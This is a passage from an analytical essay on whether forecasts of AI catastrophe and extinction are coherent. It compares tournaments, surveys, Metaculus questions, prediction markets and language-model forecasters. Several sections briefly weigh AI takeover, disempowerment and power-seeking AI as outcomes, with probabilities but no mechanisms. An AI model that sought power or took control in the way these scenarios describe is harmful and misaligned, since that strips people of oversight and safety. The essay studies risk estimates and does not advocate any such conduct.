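These are ratios of medians, so they only approximate what a typical participant believed, but they differ greatly between causes. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill everyone.

The shares also show that AI experts and superforecasters disagreed mainly about whether AI would cause a catastrophe, and had similar views on how often such a catastrophe would lead to extinction. The experts' median for extinction was almost eight times the superforecasters'. Their median for catastrophe was 5.6 times as high, but their implied share was only 1.4 times as high.

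Hadshar gives separate medians for the 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. Their median for an AI catastrophe was 1.82%, close to the 2.13% for superforecasters as a whole, but their median for extinction was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the whole group's 0.38%. Extinction's implied share of their catastrophe risk was about 5%. It isn't clear that their view deserves more weight, because superforecasters are a small social circle and may predict one another's answers more through familiarity than insight.

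The implied share also rises with the deadline:

| AI disasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |

One possible reason is that forecasters expected early AI systems to be able to cause a catastrophe but not extinction. Several teams argued that millions of people live in very remote places, and that an AI would gain little from the effort of killing them. That obstacle matters less for a far more capable system. Part of the rise could also come from the deadlines. A catastrophe in 2029 leaves only a year for extinction to follow before the 2030 question closes, while one in 2060 leaves forty years before the 2100 question closes.

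### Totals, named causes and answers of zero

In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was about twice the sum of their medians for individual causes. The mismatch is much larger for 2050. Their medians were 0.03% for AI, 0.01% for nuclear weapons and 0.0014% for non-human causes, which add up to 0.041%, against 0.3% for the total. The organisers asked about pathogens only for 2100, but adding the full 0.012% median for that date raises the sum to just 0.053%. A single forecaster with these views would have to attribute more than four-fifths of the extinction risk before 2050 to causes the organisers didn't ask about.

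Such a person's forecasts would be coherent, but it would be hard to say which risks worried them. The behaviour of medians may explain much of the gap, and so may rounding. The totals for the three dates, 0.01%, 0.3% and 1%, look like numbers people chose for their general size, while the questions about single causes gave people more reason to think about mechanisms.

A few participants answered exactly zero for extinction by 2100:

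| Cause of extinction | Answers | Zeros | Zeros from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 157 | 5 | 5 |
| AI | 163 | 7 | 6 |
| Nuclear weapons | 161 | 10 | 8 |
| Non-human causes, excluding pathogens | 159 | 9 | 6 |

Anyone who gives extinction a probability of zero must also give zero to extinction from each specific cause. Each cause should therefore have at least as many zeros as the total, and each does. A zero for extinction is also compatible with any probability of catastrophe. But conditioning on new evidence can never raise a probability of zero, so someone who gives extinction no chance would still have to give it none after watching 99.99% of humanity die, provided they had given that event some chance of happening.

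Hardly anyone who answered zero can have meant it literally. They more likely meant a number too small to be worth typing, although others did type such numbers, and the smallest non-zero answer for extinction from AI was about one in 100 billion. The zeros have little effect on a median, but a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Excluding the zeros avoids this but raises the group's estimate, because it removes the most sceptical members.

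All the medians above are in the right order, but that is weak evidence of coherence, because medians can be in order even when some participants' forecasts are not. A more direct test would count the participants who gave extinction a higher probability than catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute does not appear to have published such a count, but its public *xpt-lib* contains the anonymised forecasts, each labelled with the stage of the tournament at which it was made.

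The count will need to compare forecasts that were in force at the same time, but even these can conflict because of a delay in updating. Suppose a participant gave 5% for catastrophe and 2% for extinction, then cut the first to 1% in August but didn't revise the second until September. Their forecasts would contradict each other for a month. Using each person's last forecast on both questions would remove most of these cases.

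By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both underestimated AI progress. These results give no reason to prefer one group's long-range figures. The shared error suggests that their forecasts of AI catastrophe may have been too low for the early dates, although faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more danger.

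### What a narrow definition of existential catastrophe leaves out

Neither side in the XPT changed its views much over four months of argument. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed it with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts who were concerned about it. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

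The main question in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* covered existential catastrophe, which the Forecasting Research Institute defines as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that begins before 2100. A collapse qualifies if world output stays below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population stays below one million, for at least a million consecutive years. During the project, the concerned group's median forecast for such a catastrophe from AI fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%.

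The final figures differ by a factor of 167, far more than the eightfold gap between the XPT's groups. The Institute chose the participants because they disagreed, so the split shows how far apart informed people can be, but not how opinion is distributed. The sceptics' 0.12% is also lower than the XPT superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction alone. This looks like an inversion, but the figures come from different people and the two events are not properly nested. If AI reduced humanity to 4,000 people and their descendants rebuilt civilization ten thousand years later, that would count as extinction in the XPT but not as an existential catastrophe in the later project.

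More importantly, the definition excludes disempowerment that people survive, since an AI takeover could leave both population and output far above these limits. A commenter on the project's announcement, who shared the concerned group's general outlook, complained that the focus on extinction was confusing and possibly misleading. The commenter thought extinction was perhaps five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes from AI.

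Someone who thinks that way and gives extremely bad outcomes a 20% chance would give extinction 4%. On a chart of extinction forecasts they would appear much closer to the sceptics, even though they expect just as much to go wrong. Similarly, if Redwood Research is right that about a quarter of AI takeovers end in extinction, the project's definition misses roughly the other three quarters, except any that leave fewer than a million survivors or ruin the economy for a million years.

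The project did collect forecasts about a wider set of outcomes, but over the next thousand years instead of up to 2100. The list included:

- extinction that AI causes intentionally, unintentionally or through human misuse
- a halving of the human population because of misaligned AI
- a fall in average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse

The organisers worded the outcomes to be mutually exclusive, so their probabilities can be added. The median for all the outcomes combined was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned participants, so the groups' 167-fold disagreement almost disappeared.

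Because the deadline and the severity changed together, we can't tell exactly how much each contributed. If the annual risk implied by the sceptics' 0.12% stayed constant from 2023 onwards, the cumulative risk would be roughly 1.5% over a thousand years. Their 30% is about twenty times that, so they must either have expected AI to become much more dangerous after 2100 or have thought the milder outcomes much more likely than extinction and collapse.

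For the concerned group, the same calculation gives 1 − 0.8¹³ = 95%, since a thousand years contains about thirteen periods as long as the one from 2023 to 2100. They actually answered 40%, even though the question also included milder outcomes. They evidently believed that most of the danger would come this century. If the 40% includes the 20% for 2100, a person with both views would give a world that reached 2100 without an existential catastrophe a 20 ÷ 80 = 25% chance of one of the listed outcomes in the next nine centuries.

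The groups had similar thousand-year totals for very different reasons, so the similarity doesn't show that they nearly agreed about AI. They would still give opposite advice to someone deciding what to do in the next twenty years.

The participants also did not expect events before 2030 to settle their disagreement. They looked for short-term questions whose answers would change both sides' forecasts, much like the first branch of a conditional tree. One of the best questions was about tests of whether AI systems can operate autonomously. On average, participants' conditional forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

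### From 50 deaths to a tenth of humanity

The ninth wave of LEAP, from May and June 2026, included a question about a level of harm far below any in the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public gave 35%.

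For a catastrophe, respondents gave separate answers for a world of slow AI progress, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and one of rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert's forecasts for an AI catastrophe were:

| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
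| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Almost any catastrophe that AI directly causes would involve at least one event with 50 deaths, so the 62% should be the larger number, and it is. Dividing the catastrophe forecasts by 62% gives a rough idea of how often the experts expected a disaster on the largest scale to accompany a serious incident by 2050. The result is 1 ÷ 62 = 1.6% for slow progress and 5 ÷ 62 = 8% for rapid progress. Even the 8% is probably too high, because the 62% covers all possible rates of progress, and experts would presumably have given a higher figure for the smaller event if the question had assumed rapid progress.

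Forecasters also pictured different scenarios at the two levels. For the smaller event, they most often expected AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack, followed by accidents involving military systems. Few such accidents could kill 830 million people. Some respondents argued that smaller disasters would make the largest one less likely by frightening governments into adopting protective rules. This argument is compatible with nesting. A 50-death accident in 2032 may lower the chance of a catastrophe in 2045, but any catastrophe that does happen also passes the smaller threshold.

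The published summary is easy to misread on the chance of an early incident. It reports that experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the major harm event occurs by 2035, if it occurs at all. The next sentence gives a 25% chance by 2031 without repeating that condition, but the condition most likely applies to both figures. On that reading, the median expert's unconditional chance is about 0.62 × 25% = 16% by 2031 and 0.62 × 50% = 31% by 2035.

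If the one in four were instead an overall probability, the figure for 2031 would be 25%. Both readings are coherent with the 31% for 2035 and the 62% for 2050, but the conditional reading fits the sentence before it and is safer to use.

LEAP's median expert attributed 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress. In the slow case, dividing the 2% risk from AI by 0.30 suggests a total risk of around 7%, of which about 5 points would be worlds with a catastrophe but none caused by AI. The rapid case gives the same 5 points (15% total − 10% from AI). On these rough figures, experts thought that faster AI progress would increase the risk from AI and leave other risks about the same.

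A coherent respondent's ratio of AI risk to total risk cannot exceed 1. The summary doesn't report how many respondents exceeded 1 or how the analysts treated their answers. It is hard to infer the number of violations from the median, because a median of 67% could come from a panel with none or from one in which almost half the members gave an impossible ratio. Capping the impossible ratios at 1 would not change the median, but excluding those respondents would lower it.

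There is reason to expect more violations in the rapid scenario. When respondents attribute almost all of the risk to AI, the two probabilities are nearly equal, and a small error can put them in the wrong order. With the factor-of-two errors described earlier, a person who truly puts AI at 67% of the total would give AI a higher probability than the total 34% of the time if the errors are independent, and 18% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.8. With a true share of 30%, the figures are 11% and 0.3%. Counting the ratios above 1 in each scenario would be a simple way to test the noise explanation, and the Institute already has the data.

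### One hundred points for each of 24 risks

The 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues avoids that kind of error by making it impossible to enter. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, which hosts the study's severity data, gives the definitions the experts saw. Three of the ten kinds of harm show how the scale works:

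| Level | Deaths | Financial loss | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| Minor | None | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| Catastrophic | Over 1 million | Over $100 billion | Global collapse of democracy |

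If an expert gives 20 points to catastrophic harm and 30 to severe harm, the chance of severe harm or worse is 50%. However the expert assigns the other points, that chance can't be lower than the 20% for catastrophic harm, and the same holds for averages across experts. The scale does have a gap, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap, which appeared when they raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cause that much damage in a year.

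Assuming that organisations and governments add no new protections against AI risks, the experts gave these averages for the five risks with the highest expected severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% |
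| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Three risks tie at an average severity of 3.49, but their chances of catastrophic harm range from 16.6% to 21.5%. Together, the average and the chance of catastrophic harm limit the possible chances of the levels in between. An average on this scale equals 1 plus the chances of reaching at least level 2, level 3, level 4 and level 5. For dangerous capabilities, the first three of those chances must add up to 3.49 − 1 − 0.215 = 2.275. None of them can exceed 1, so the chance of severe harm or worse (level 4 or above) is at least 27.5%. It is at most about 76%, because it can't exceed the chance of reaching level 2 or the chance of reaching level 3.

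The probabilities themselves are less reliable than their order. Partition dependence would pull each answer towards 20 points, and several of the catastrophe figures are close to 20%. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would give nearly the same figure for dangerous capabilities as the panel did.

The forecasts for each risk are coherent, but nothing in the design ties the 24 risks together. Experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030, but Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the 18 were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, that probability would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way, and catastrophic outcomes are likely to be correlated.

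The calculation is very sensitive to that correlation:

| How 18 risks of 10% each are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All happen together or not at all | 10% |
| One world in five is dangerous, and there each risk has a 50% chance | 20% |
| Independent | 85% |

In all three rows, the expected number of risks that turn catastrophic is 18 × 10% = 1.8. So anyone who accepts the individual figures but thinks the chance of at least one catastrophe is only 20% must expect about nine of the 18 to turn catastrophic if any do (1.8 ÷ 0.20).

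That is less absurd than it sounds, because one disaster can count under several risks. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* also lists false information, the loss of a shared reality and large-scale disinformation as three separate risks, though one collapse of public trust could qualify as all three. Competitive dynamics is hardly a separate disaster, since the danger of an AI race is that it makes developers release the unsafe systems that other entries describe.

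The experts also rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people answered for each. The 18 averages therefore come from different, overlapping groups, and perhaps no single expert holds all of them. If one trusts the group that rated dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, it is defensible to conclude that the chance of at least one catastrophe, as the study defines it, is no lower than that. The 85% figure depends on an assumption that the study's own descriptions contradict.

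Even 21.5% by September 2030 is hard to reconcile with LEAP. Every Delphi catastrophe would meet LEAP's death or financial threshold for a major harm event, because a million deaths is more than 50 and both financial limits are $100 billion. LEAP's event should therefore be at least as probable over a similar period, but its experts gave about 16% by 2031 on the conditional reading. If the one in four is instead an overall probability, 25% is just high enough to remove the inversion, so readers who overlook the condition won't notice the conflict.

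These figures could differ without any individual having contradicted themselves. The Delphi experts could count harms that LEAP leaves out, such as a worldwide loss of privacy. Their figures are also means, which a few very worried people would affect much more than they would LEAP's medians. The Delphi experts specialise in AI risk and rated the dangers closest to their own work. Saeri and colleagues accept that such specialists may be more worried than experts in general and less well calibrated than practised forecasters.

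A comparison with the XPT is easier to get wrong, because both studies use the word "catastrophic" but the XPT's threshold was about 800 times as many deaths as the Delphi study's. The XPT's AI experts gave a 0.35% chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030, and its superforecasters gave 0.01%. The Delphi figure for dangerous capabilities is 61 times the experts' figure and more than 2,000 times the superforecasters'.

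## Forecasting platforms, prediction markets and AI forecasters

A question on Metaculus can stay open for decades, and any user can answer it. In October 2018 a user called Tamay began the Ragnarök series there, which divides the path to near-extinction into three steps:

1. Will the human population fall by at least 10% within any five-year period before 2100?
2. If it does, will a particular cause, such as AI or nuclear war, be responsible?
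3. If that cause produces such a catastrophe, will the population fall by at least 95%?

In August 2025, 398 people gave a 35% chance on Tamay's *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (2018), and the forecast was 33% two months later. On Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series*, 468 forecasters gave AI a 25% chance of being the cause in June 2026. On a 2019 question in the same series, 309 forecasters gave an AI catastrophe a 30% chance of reducing the population by at least 95% in November 2025. By the product rule, the probability of near-extinction from AI is 0.33 × 0.25 × 0.30, or about 2.5%.

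Those figures come from different months. Metaculus lists related forecasts beside each question, which makes it possible to build the chain for a single month:

| Step | October 2024 | October 2025 | Newest figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| AI is the cause, given such a fall | 37% | 27% | 25% |
| Population falls by at least 95%, given an AI catastrophe | 68% | 26% | 30% |
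| Near-extinction caused by AI | 7.5% | 2.3% | 2.5% |

The implied risk fell by more than two-thirds in a year, mostly because of the last step. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* page showed that step at 68%, with 226 forecasters. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) lists the same step at 26%, with 299 forecasters. Combining a 2024 answer with a 2025 answer can therefore produce a contradiction that no forecaster held.

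In *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, Tamay estimated the probability of near-extinction from any cause by adding the chained probabilities for each cause. The sum was 3.67%, or 3.64% if the causes are independent. The forecasts imply a probability of at least 2.6%, the figure for AI, which is the largest for any single cause, so the sum overstates the implied probability by at most about one percentage point.

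### Pairs of forecasts that clash

An early complaint about Metaculus was that it gave a 1% chance of more than 95% of humans dying by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction by the same date. These forecasts are incoherent because extinction would include the death of more than 95% of humans, so it can't be the more likely outcome.

MichaelDickens (2025), in *Is It So Much to Ask for a Nice Reliable Aggregated X-Risk*, described a different discrepancy. Metaculus gave extinction by 2100 a 0.3% chance, while the Ragnarök series implied a chance of near-extinction of 12.16% using the community's ordinary forecasts and 3.66% using the "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to people with good track records.

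Here the narrower event, extinction, has the lower probability, as it should. A commenter called skmmcj made this point in reply, using newer figures. A 35% chance of a catastrophe and a 10% chance that a catastrophe kills 95% of people give a 3.5% chance of near-extinction, compared with 0.5% for extinction. The two forecasts are consistent if about 14% of near-extinctions end in extinction (0.5 ÷ 3.5). With MichaelDickens's own figures the share is 8% or 2.5%, which is low but not contradictory.

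However, Metaculus asks forecasters for nearly that share, the probability of extinction within 20 years if the population falls below 400 million, about 5% of today's. In October 2025, the question's 44 forecasters gave 22%. Multiplying 12.16% by 22% gives a 2.7% probability of extinction, nine times the 0.3% that MichaelDickens quotes. Two forecasts can therefore be compatible with each other but incompatible once a third is added, although the 20-year limit and the different dates may explain part of the gap here.

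The October 2025 figures are much more consistent. Forecasters gave a 33% chance of catastrophe, a 10% chance that the population loss would then reach 95%, and a 22% chance of extinction after that, which together imply a 0.7% chance of extinction (0.33 × 0.10 × 0.22). The direct forecast on jzima's *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (2017) was 1%, from about 1,800 people. The 20-year limit probably excludes few of the AI cases, since forecasters expected an AI catastrophe around April 2036 and, if AI caused extinction, the last death around February 2046.

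The harder contradiction in MichaelDickens's exchange is between 12.16% and 3.5%, which are both given as the chance of near-extinction from any cause. Of the forecasts Metaculus displayed in August 2025, the highest chance of a catastrophe reaching 95% was 23.9%, for "other risks". If no cause had a higher figure and the causes' shares added up to 100%, the chance of near-extinction could be at most 0.35 × 23.9% = 8.4%. The 12.16% was therefore probably calculated from older, higher answers, or from shares that add up to more than 100%.

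The forecasts still clashed in October 2025, as they had early on. The forecast was 2% on lbiii's question, about AI reducing humanity to fewer than 5,000 people, but 1% on jzima's, about extinction from any cause. A person could hold both views only by expecting at least half of these AI disasters to leave a few survivors in 2100. Rounding may exaggerate the difference, but few people probably had such a specific outcome in mind.

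### A total that nobody updated

The most striking example is in Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* (2021), a summary of the series. After an update in September 2023 it gave AI alone a 3.39% chance of causing near-extinction, but put near-extinction from all causes at about 1.9%. The earlier table, from June 2022, is still on the page:

| Cause | Catastrophe, 2022 | Near-extinction, 2022 | Catastrophe, 2023 | Near-extinction, 2023 |
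|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 3.06% | 1.56% | 6.16% | 3.39% |
| Other risks | 1.36% | 0.11% | 1.52% | 0.13% |
| Engineered pathogens | 2.21% | 0.07% | 1.52% | 0.07% |
| Nuclear war | 1.87% | 0.06% | 2.86% | 0.06% |
| Nanotechnology | 0.17% | 0.06% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Climate change | 0.51% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Natural pandemics | 0.51% | Not given | 0.62% | Not given |
| Sum | 9.69% | 1.87% | 12.70% | 3.66% |

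The 2022 column adds up to 1.87%, so Tamay almost certainly replaced the table in 2023 and forgot to update the total, which should have become about 3.7%. The summary also describes AI as at least five times as likely to cause near-extinction as all other risks combined. That matches the 2022 figures too (1.56 ÷ 0.31 = 5.0), but the 2023 ratio is almost 13.

A third, even older sentence names nuclear war and engineered pathogens as the most likely causes of a catastrophe, although AI ranks above both in 2022 and 2023. Those two causes did rank highest in the original version, which survives as a podcast reading of Tamay's *Some global catastrophic risk estimates*. In that version, the totals of 13.85% for catastrophe and 2.34% for near-extinction match the table to within 0.01 percentage points if the causes are independent.

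The current total for catastrophe, about 17%, matches neither later table. It can't come from combining the listed causes, because it is higher than the sum of their probabilities, and the chance of at least one occurring can't exceed that sum. It may come from the general question about a 10% fall, for which Tamay's essay used 18%. These contradictions are editing mistakes and aren't evidence that any forecaster reasoned badly.

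### Why the forecasts drift apart

Far more people answer the well-known question about extinction than the more technical ones. About 1,800 forecasters gave a probability of extinction, but only 44 answered the question about extinction after the population falls below 400 million. Because each figure summarises a different group, the figures can be inconsistent even if each forecaster's own answers are consistent. In a discussion of Tamay's summary, a commenter called alexrjl gave this reason for not drawing conclusions from small gaps between the questions.

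Old forecasts may add to the problem, because someone who answered 0.3% for extinction in 2018 may since have changed their mind about AI without returning to the site. Tamay's essay suggests that the people most concerned about catastrophes are more likely to enter and update forecasts, so answers to the conditional questions would reflect that group's opinions more than answers to the general question do. MichaelDickens quotes a forecaster, Linch, who guessed that a single comment had moved the community's estimates by about 10%, so many forecasters may not hold their answers firmly.

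The scoring incentive most affects forecasts of extinction, the narrowest event. Suppose a forecaster believes extinction has a 10% chance and enters the probability p. Their Brier score is 2p² if humanity survives and 2(1 − p)² if it does not. Averaged over both outcomes, their expected score is best if they enter their true belief, 10%. If only survivors care about their scores, the second term disappears and the best answer is zero, as the Metaculus user joked.

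Linch thought that forecasters might take this joke seriously. Another commenter, Pablo, replied that the reward is too remote to influence anyone who cares even slightly about accuracy. Pablo estimated a 6% chance that Metaculus will exist in 2100, a 1% chance that the user will be alive then, and a 15% chance that a surviving user will still care about the points, which multiply to roughly one in 10,000. Linch thought the chance of being alive was somewhat higher, and Pablo conceded that the argument may have some force for questions with earlier deadlines.

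Pablo's reply is persuasive for 2100. The incentive also lowers forecasts of extinction while leaving forecasts of survivable catastrophes mostly unchanged, so it would not produce a violation. It could help explain why Metaculus showed 0.3% for extinction and 3.66% for near-extinction, but not why it once showed 2% for extinction and 1% for near-extinction.

### How traders correct a nesting error

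On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as a rough probability. Contradictory prices give traders a reason to remove the contradiction. Suppose "yes" on extinction by 2100 costs 5 cents and "yes" on catastrophe by 2100 costs 3 cents. A trader can buy "yes" on catastrophe for 3 cents and "no" on extinction for 95 cents, for a total of 98 cents:

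| Outcome | "Yes" on catastrophe pays | "No" on extinction pays | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | $0 | $1 | 2 cents |
| Catastrophe with survivors | $1 | $1 | $1.02 |
| Extinction | $1 | $0 | 2 cents, on paper |

The purchases raise the price of catastrophe and lower the price of extinction, and traders can keep profiting until catastrophe is priced at least as high as extinction. Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so they earn nothing by making this correction.

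The trade is much less attractive for extinction than it looks. Turning 98 cents into a dollar between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 yields about 0.03% a year. If the trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, a dollar in 2100 would be worth only 5.5 cents now. The guaranteed part of the profit would then justify the wait only if the extinction contract cost at least 94.5 cents more than the catastrophe contract. A gap of about 4 cents would be enough if the contracts settled in a year. A trader might get out sooner if the prices converged, but nothing forces the prices to converge before settlement.

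No one can collect the payment in the last row of the table, because "Yes" on extinction pays out only when no one is alive to spend the money. A trader who considers extinction 30% likely has no reason to hold "Yes" to the end, and can profit only by selling it later to someone more worried. A price near zero is therefore poor evidence that traders think extinction is improbable.

Waiting also distorts prices for events that people can survive. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, describe a contract on the prediction market Polymarket about whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. For months "no" cost about 96 cents, which seems to imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A buyer would have earned about 4.2% for locking up money for most of the year, so the price is compatible with near certainty that nothing would happen. Gebele and Matthes express this as

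price = probability × discount for waiting

One study estimated the discount traders apply for waiting until settlement, using contracts whose outcome was almost certain. Correcting for it removed 48–88% of the tendency for such contracts to be cheaper when settlement was further away. Polymarket later began paying 4% a year on some long-dated positions, which reduces the cost of waiting but doesn't change the fact that no one could collect a payout after extinction. When forecasts of extinction differ by tenths of a percentage point, even a small discount can be larger than the difference.

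### What traders earn from inconsistent prices

*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders extracted about $40 million from inconsistent prices on Polymarket questions that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. Almost all of it came from individual markets whose prices didn't add up to a dollar.

Traders earned very little from inconsistencies between separate markets. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to compare 46,360 pairs of markets about the 2024 US election, and after further checks they confirmed that 13 pairs were logically linked in the way they required. The profits they list from those pairs come to about $95,000, or 0.25% of the total. Opportunities tended to appear when there was little trading, and their maximum profit averaged around $100.

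The search would have missed most nesting errors, so this doesn't mean they are rare. It compared only markets with the same end date, which excludes pairs such as "by 2050" and "by 2100". It also required a set of outcomes in one market to match a set in the other exactly. Saguillo and colleagues left one-way implications, such as winning a final implying winning the semi-final, for future work. They also ignored moments when any contract cost more than 95 cents, as "no" on extinction usually would.

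Finding pairs of markets where one event implies the other takes careful reading of the rules. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026), the instructions for judging whether a pair has this relationship include ignoring "contrived edge cases". That is sensible for elections, but for extinction it could mean missing the difference between no survivors and 3,000 surviving islanders.

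More recent evidence from Polymarket supports the idea that pricing errors last longer when traders must wait to profit from correcting them. In a market with three possible winners, A, B and C, "no" on A plus "no" on B pays the same as $1 plus "yes" on C. Polymarket lets traders convert the first combination into the second immediately, but not the reverse. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) found that pricing errors were much rarer in the direction that allows conversion. Of an estimated $1.12 million in profits, $1.086 million came from conversions and only $32,000 from holding complete sets until settlement.

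Their total is far below that of Saguillo and colleagues, probably in part because they required traders to have acquired a converted set within about ten seconds, while the earlier study allowed about an hour. The conversion tool links only outcomes within one event, so traders who find extinction priced above catastrophe in two separate markets would have to wait for settlement or hope that the prices converge.

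### Whether language models keep nested forecasts in order

Researchers began testing language models for coherence because it let them find errors without knowing the right answers, as it does with human forecasts of extinction. In 2023, Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr found that GPT-4 made forecasts in which sports records got worse over time, which is impossible. In 2024, Zhu and Griffiths tested several families of models and found that the models' probability judgments were systematically incoherent, according to *Revealed Rationality* (2026).

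*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, introduced a measure of how serious a contradiction is. It treats the model's forecasts as prices and calculates the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker with a $1 subsidy. A set of forecasts fails the check if that profit is at least 0.01. For a narrower event with probability a and a wider one with a lower probability b, the definition gives

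profit = −2 × ln(√(ab) + √((1 − a)(1 − b)))

This threshold is too lenient for small probabilities, even though the measure is more sensitive near 0 and 1 than in the middle:

| Narrower event | Wider event | Guaranteed profit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 0.0102 | Fails |
| 10% | 5% | 0.0093 | Passes |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.0047 | Passes |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0495 | Fails |

A model would pass if it gave the medians from the survey of AI researchers, 10% for loss of control and 5% for the general event. It would also pass if it rated extinction ten times as likely as catastrophe, provided both probabilities were small enough. A test for catastrophe forecasts should count every case where the narrower event gets the higher probability, and report the ratio of the two probabilities as well as the possible profit.

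Later results appear to conflict on whether language models forecast nested events consistently. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which reports results from the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, concludes that most models handle mutually exclusive and nested markets correctly and that this ability is "largely mature". But Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, found that forecasting systems built on language models still violate nesting rules, although these systems are now competitive with expert human forecasters. One likely reason is that developers usually give such a system each question separately. A model that correctly infers that winning by 5% implies winning by 1% can still give inconsistent forecasts when it never sees the two questions together, as people did in the experiments on nested events.

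Yuan and colleagues tested a remedy on GPT-5.1 with access to a news search. For each question, another model wrote related ones, including a chain of nested events, and GPT-5.1 forecast them all separately. A smaller model then read the whole group, with the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised each number. Yuan and colleagues had trained it to be accurate and coherent while staying close to the original forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026:

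| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in nesting violations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −82.5% |
| Average of ten separate runs | −6.6% | −53.5% |
| Adjustment to a coherent set, ignoring the reasoning | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without special training | +4.0% | −100% |

The untrained model removed every nesting violation but raised the Brier score, which means the forecasts became less accurate. Without the reasoning, the trained model's improvement in the Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%. When two forecasts conflict, the arguments behind them can reveal an oversight in one that the numbers alone would not.

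Averaging ten independent answers reduces random error by 68% (1 − 1 ÷ √10), so if the violations were purely random, they should have fallen by at least that much. Averaging ten runs reduced them by 53.5%, which suggests that some of them recur from run to run.

The questions came from prediction markets and regularly updated datasets, and all of them resolved soon enough to score, so the smaller model could learn from the outcomes which of two conflicting forecasts to rely on. Questions about extinction by 2100 provide no such feedback, so it isn't known whether the gain in accuracy would carry over to them.

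## Ways of asking that keep the answers coherent

Researchers can prevent an inversion by asking for the chance of the wider event, then for the chance of the narrower event if the wider one happens, and multiplying the two. No conditional probability exceeds 100%, so the product can never be higher than the probability of the wider event.

### A chain of conditional questions

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of six such questions, all with a deadline of 2070. The first is about AI systems that make plans, understand what gaining power over people would achieve, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. Each later question is conditional on a yes to all the earlier ones. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to superforecasters, and Carlsmith reports their May 2023 medians in *Superforecasting the premises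 in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Step | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% | 10.4% |
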